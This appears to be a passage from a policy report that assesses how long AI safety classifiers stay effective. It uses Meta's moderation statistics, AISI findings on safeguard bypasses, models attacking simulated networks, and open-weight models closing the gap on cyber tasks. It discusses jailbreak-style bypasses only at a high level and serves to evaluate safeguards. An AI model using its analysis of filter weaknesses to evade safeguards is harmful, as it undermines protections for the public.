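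Social Media Today also reports that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters, and concludes that users were seeing more bullying. The proactive rate alone can't show this, but the rise in prevalence gives it some support. Bullying went from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, an increase of about 15%. Meta attributes the increase to a burst of such posts in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that even small increases can be noticeable on a platform with billions of posts a day.

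SMEX, another digital rights group, objects that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses hate speech, so the figures from before and after aren't comparable. This is a strong objection for hateful conduct, because a post that the rules no longer forbid is counted as neither a violation nor a miss.

The objection seems weaker for violent and graphic content, which wasn't the main subject of the rule changes. Meta's reports give these figures for Facebook:

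| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

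Each of these reports describes prevalence as consistent for most types of violation, with a few exceptions, but together they show that this measure tripled in eighteen months. Because the labelling changed, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the new policy, though Meta attributes part of the first increase to its work on mistakes. An assessor should plot the whole series, because comparing each quarter only with the previous one hides a slow rise.

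Precision has improved, particularly on Instagram. Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, up from just over 90% and 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Meta says the measure covers most enforcement actions, but not all.

The most encouraging part of the episode for AI developers is that Meta kept searching automatically for the most severe harms when it gave up much of the search for lesser ones. A developer under similar pressure would probably drop a filter for rude language long before one for nerve agents.

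### Replacing reviewers with language models

Most of the platform record comes from older and smaller classifiers, and Meta is now replacing many of these, along with many of its reviewers, with large language models. In March 2026 Meta promised to do this only where the new systems had consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests. It says the new systems cover the languages that 98% of people online speak, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, but these figures are hard to compare because 80 languages could already cover most people online. One of the new systems found 5,000 scams a day that no review team had caught, in which people were being tricked into giving up their login details. Another cut user reports of impersonated public figures by 80%.

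Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported at the same time that Meta would rely less on outside moderation companies, which have included Accenture. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says language models have already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta wants to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relays a similar account from Axios, although the headline applies the 90% to staff rather than to reviews.

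The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says its models have made 13% fewer errors than people since March while catching 10% more violations. An insider told the newspaper that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid change.

An improvement of 13% is useful but modest. If 10% of human reviewers' removals were wrong and the models made 13% fewer such errors, 8.7% would still be wrong. How long the models stay effective depends less on their current error rate than on how well they cope with new slang and tactics. Meta thinks they will cope well. In a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it lists drug sales and scams, where opponents "are constantly changing their tactics", among the work better suited to technology.

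If Meta is right, the older record is too pessimistic about modern guard models. But Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, and the company is laying off many of the contractors who make them. It says experts will still train and test the systems and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It is still unclear whether a smaller group can label enough new material.

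### Why the platform record may carry over

Scholars of moderation have long argued that better software won't remove its problems, because they come from the task itself. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic Content Moderation*, warn that even a well-optimised system can conceal the political choices behind its decisions and make those decisions harder to audit. Tarleton Gillespie (2020), in *Content Moderation, AI, and the Question of Scale*, doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively.

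The same problem arises when an AI company writes a constitution. Anthropic's decision to restrict help with building language models was a choice about who should make progress in AI, and a more accurate classifier would only have enforced that choice better. Disputes over such choices can end the use of a filter even when it works as designed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument about context to AI in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds afterwards. A filter has the same difficulty distinguishing the hospital's security consultant from the thief with a stolen password.

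Mike Masnick (2019), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* that nobody can moderate well at scale. If Facebook judged 350 million photos a day with 99.9% accuracy, it would still make 350,000 mistakes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) accepts in *Governing Online Speech* that errors are inevitable and concludes that platforms should decide which kinds of error they prefer.

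This argument is correct, and it implies that a filter will always produce angry users, who can eventually wear down the operator's willingness to keep running it. Meta's change of policy fits this quite well. But the argument doesn't imply that filters decay. A platform could make 350,000 mistakes a day for ten years and reasonably think its filter worth running.

Budget cuts are a further risk, because safety work competes with everything else a company could fund and a filter's successes mostly go unseen. Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on Fable 5's safeguards, and it could move them again.

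### Testing the claimed differences

Developers reply that their filters have several advantages over a platform's. One is a narrow subject, and the evidence for it is mixed. Narrowing the 2025 classifiers to chemical weapons did reduce refusals, but a filter stays narrow only while its developer is worried about a narrow set of threats. Fable 5's filters covered almost all of biology, much of cybersecurity and some work on language models. When Anthropic made the language-model safeguard visible, it told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers "to respond to new threats".

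Seeing the whole exchange is a more reliable advantage, and Anthropic's paid tests support this. But it doesn't help when someone splits a project across several accounts.

Probes that read the model's internal activity are cheap, so an operator is more likely to keep paying for them. But they need extra upkeep, because a probe's error rates can jump when the main model changes, a problem that a platform's text classifier doesn't have.

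Developers also control every copy of a model that they serve from their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all need control over access, which a developer permanently loses by publishing the model's weights. With that control, Anthropic could replace Fable 5's cyber classifier for everyone at once.

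But Facebook controls its own servers just as fully, and its classifiers still needed constant repair. Control makes repairs quicker but no less frequent. The more important difference is that someone who leaves Facebook loses an audience, whereas someone refused by one AI model can ask another and may lose nothing.

The last claim is that high stakes justify blocking more, and Meta's decision to keep its filters for severe harms supports it. But Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter less than two months after the model's first release. Anthropic says it has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for professionals. Developers can start with a very broad filter when the stakes are high, but customers don't seem to tolerate one for long.

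There is good evidence that the best safeguards have become harder to get past. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort with one as with the other. At that ratio, a 15-minute task would take ten hours, which would put off most casual users, though a determined group could easily put in the time. However, AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

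Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It aims to make serious bypasses difficult and to find them before criminals do. Spam filters remain useful in a similar way, which suggests that a beatable filter can still be worth having if its misses do little enough harm or it can be repaired quickly enough.

### Rare harm and a single success

Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in one quarter, so it has plenty of recent examples for retraining and testing its software. A developer that filters weapon requests may have very few real cases. Suppose 50 people a year make a serious attempt, one request each, and the filter's recall falls from 95% to 80%. It would then catch 40 requests instead of 47 or 48, a difference that could easily come from chance or from fewer attempts. The developer could lose a good deal of protection without seeing anything unusual in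 its records.

A miss also matters more. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and people make 300 separate attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Almost everybody would be happy with a spam filter that had the same recall. The calculation overstates the danger if building the weapon takes dozens of detailed answers, since a single leak would then be of little use, and understates it if one method of evasion works on every question.

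For severe harms, the length of each failure can therefore matter more than the average miss rate. Suppose that after each repair a working filter lasts *T* days before somebody finds a serious bypass, that the operator takes *D* days to notice, and that the repair takes another *R* days. The share of time for which the filter is open to that attack is

(*D* + *R*) / (*T* + *D* + *R*)

If *T* is 180 days, *R* is 20 and the operator notices each bypass at once, the filter is open 10% of the time. If the operator takes 100 days to notice, it is open 40% of the time. Even instant repair would reduce that only to about 36%, so the operator would gain far more from finding bypasses sooner.

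### When the same help is available elsewhere

A filter that still works can also lose its purpose if people can get the same help from an open-weight model. AISI measured how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones on cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

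AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It regards the longer test as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large improvements that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the testers.

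Later results don't show the gap closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on it, matches the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart also tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on attacking software.

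The gap looks smaller in tests of how well models break into networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that an open DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives in tests by the company Vals, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. In the harder of two scenarios, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

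Free alternatives raise the best threshold for blocking. Suppose a wrongful block costs $5 and a miss costs $100,000, as before, but 90% of the people the filter stops could get equally good help from an open model. A miss then adds only $10,000 of expected harm, so the threshold should rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,000. An operator that keeps the old threshold will block many harmless people while preventing little additional harm.

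The gap also limits how long a filter needs to last. AISI calls it preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A cyber filter that holds for seven months may have done most of the good it can for models at that level of ability.

Each stronger model then starts a new period. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured the capabilities that a filter now has to guard. The simulation had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the difference in results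 suggests that a cyber filter on these models has to guard much more capability than one on GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these comparisons covers biology, where open models might trail by more or less than they do in cybersecurity. A biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill. An assessor therefore shouldn't use the 4-to-7-month figure to decide when a biology filter has become pointless.

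### A checklist for the assessor

These questions apply to any input or output classifier. The answers should be dated, because a good test result from a year ago may reflect a different model and different users.

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can a specialist decide from the text alone? | Labels that several specialists gave the same texts separately | The policy gains exceptions, or more cases depend on who is asking |
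| Has the filter's subject grown? | Every dated version of the policy | New topics arrive without new tests |
| How does the operator find misses? | Results from paid testers and samples of unflagged traffic | Outsiders discover most of the serious bypasses |
| How long does a failure last? | Dates of the first known use, discovery and repair of each bypass | The periods get longer |
| Are users being blocked more? | False positive rates before and after each repair | Each repair adds false flags and nobody removes old ones |
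| Is the filter being loosened blindly? | Miss rates before and after each cut in blocking | The operator announces fewer blocks but no miss rate |
| Would it survive a new main model? | Recall and false positives at the live threshold since the last update | Flag rates jump on the day of an update |
| Would it survive a budget cut? | Next year's staff and computing costs, with a person responsible | Reviewers leave before their replacement has passed its tests |
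| Does it still prevent harm? | The best open-weight model's results on the same tasks | An open model catches up and the threshold stays the same |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one bad answer can outweigh the rest. If an operator has no way of finding what its filter misses, nobody can say how well the filter works, even if it is cheap and popular. If an open model already gives the same help, a nearly perfect filter may be a waste of money.

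The quick repair of Fable 5's cyber filter and the channel for outside reports are good signs, but the unpublished rise in false flags is a bad one. The filter will probably last as long as Anthropic sells the model, but the parts that block what weaker models can already do should have an expiry date.

The biology filter's main weakness is that no miss rate is available for it. The 2025 chemical weapons classifier is better in this respect, but its operator has few real cases in which to notice drift.

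An assessor should also say when the verdict expires. Six months seems reasonable for a cyber filter, since that is roughly how long open models take to catch up. The assessor should bring the date forward if any warning sign in the table appears or the main model is replaced.

### Three predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the evidence in this section, and the probabilities are rough judgements. No organisation named here has made them.

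1. **By 30 September 2027, AISI will report that an open-weight model has taken over the Zero Energy network (about 60%).** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A gap of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027, and even the older gap of 10 months would put it in July. Kimi K3's poor results on attacking software are the main reason for doubt. If AISI tests several leading open models on the network and all of them fail, the prediction is wrong. If it publishes no such test, the prediction is void.

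2. **By 31 December 2027, outside testers will publicly report a universal bypass of the classifiers on a leading closed model released in 2027, and its developer will repair the filter and keep it (about 80%).** AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities in every system makes the bypass likely. The history of spam filters and Meta's treatment of severe harms make the repair likely. The prediction fails if nobody reports such a bypass, or if the developer responds by abandoning the filter.

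3. **Meta's figures for the first half of 2027 will put enforcement precision on Facebook below 95% (about 80%).** Precision there moved only from just over 90% to about 91% in the period when language models were taking over much of the reviewing. If it reaches 95% without another large fall in removals or a change in how Meta measures it, language models will have done much better at judging context than the older record suggests.
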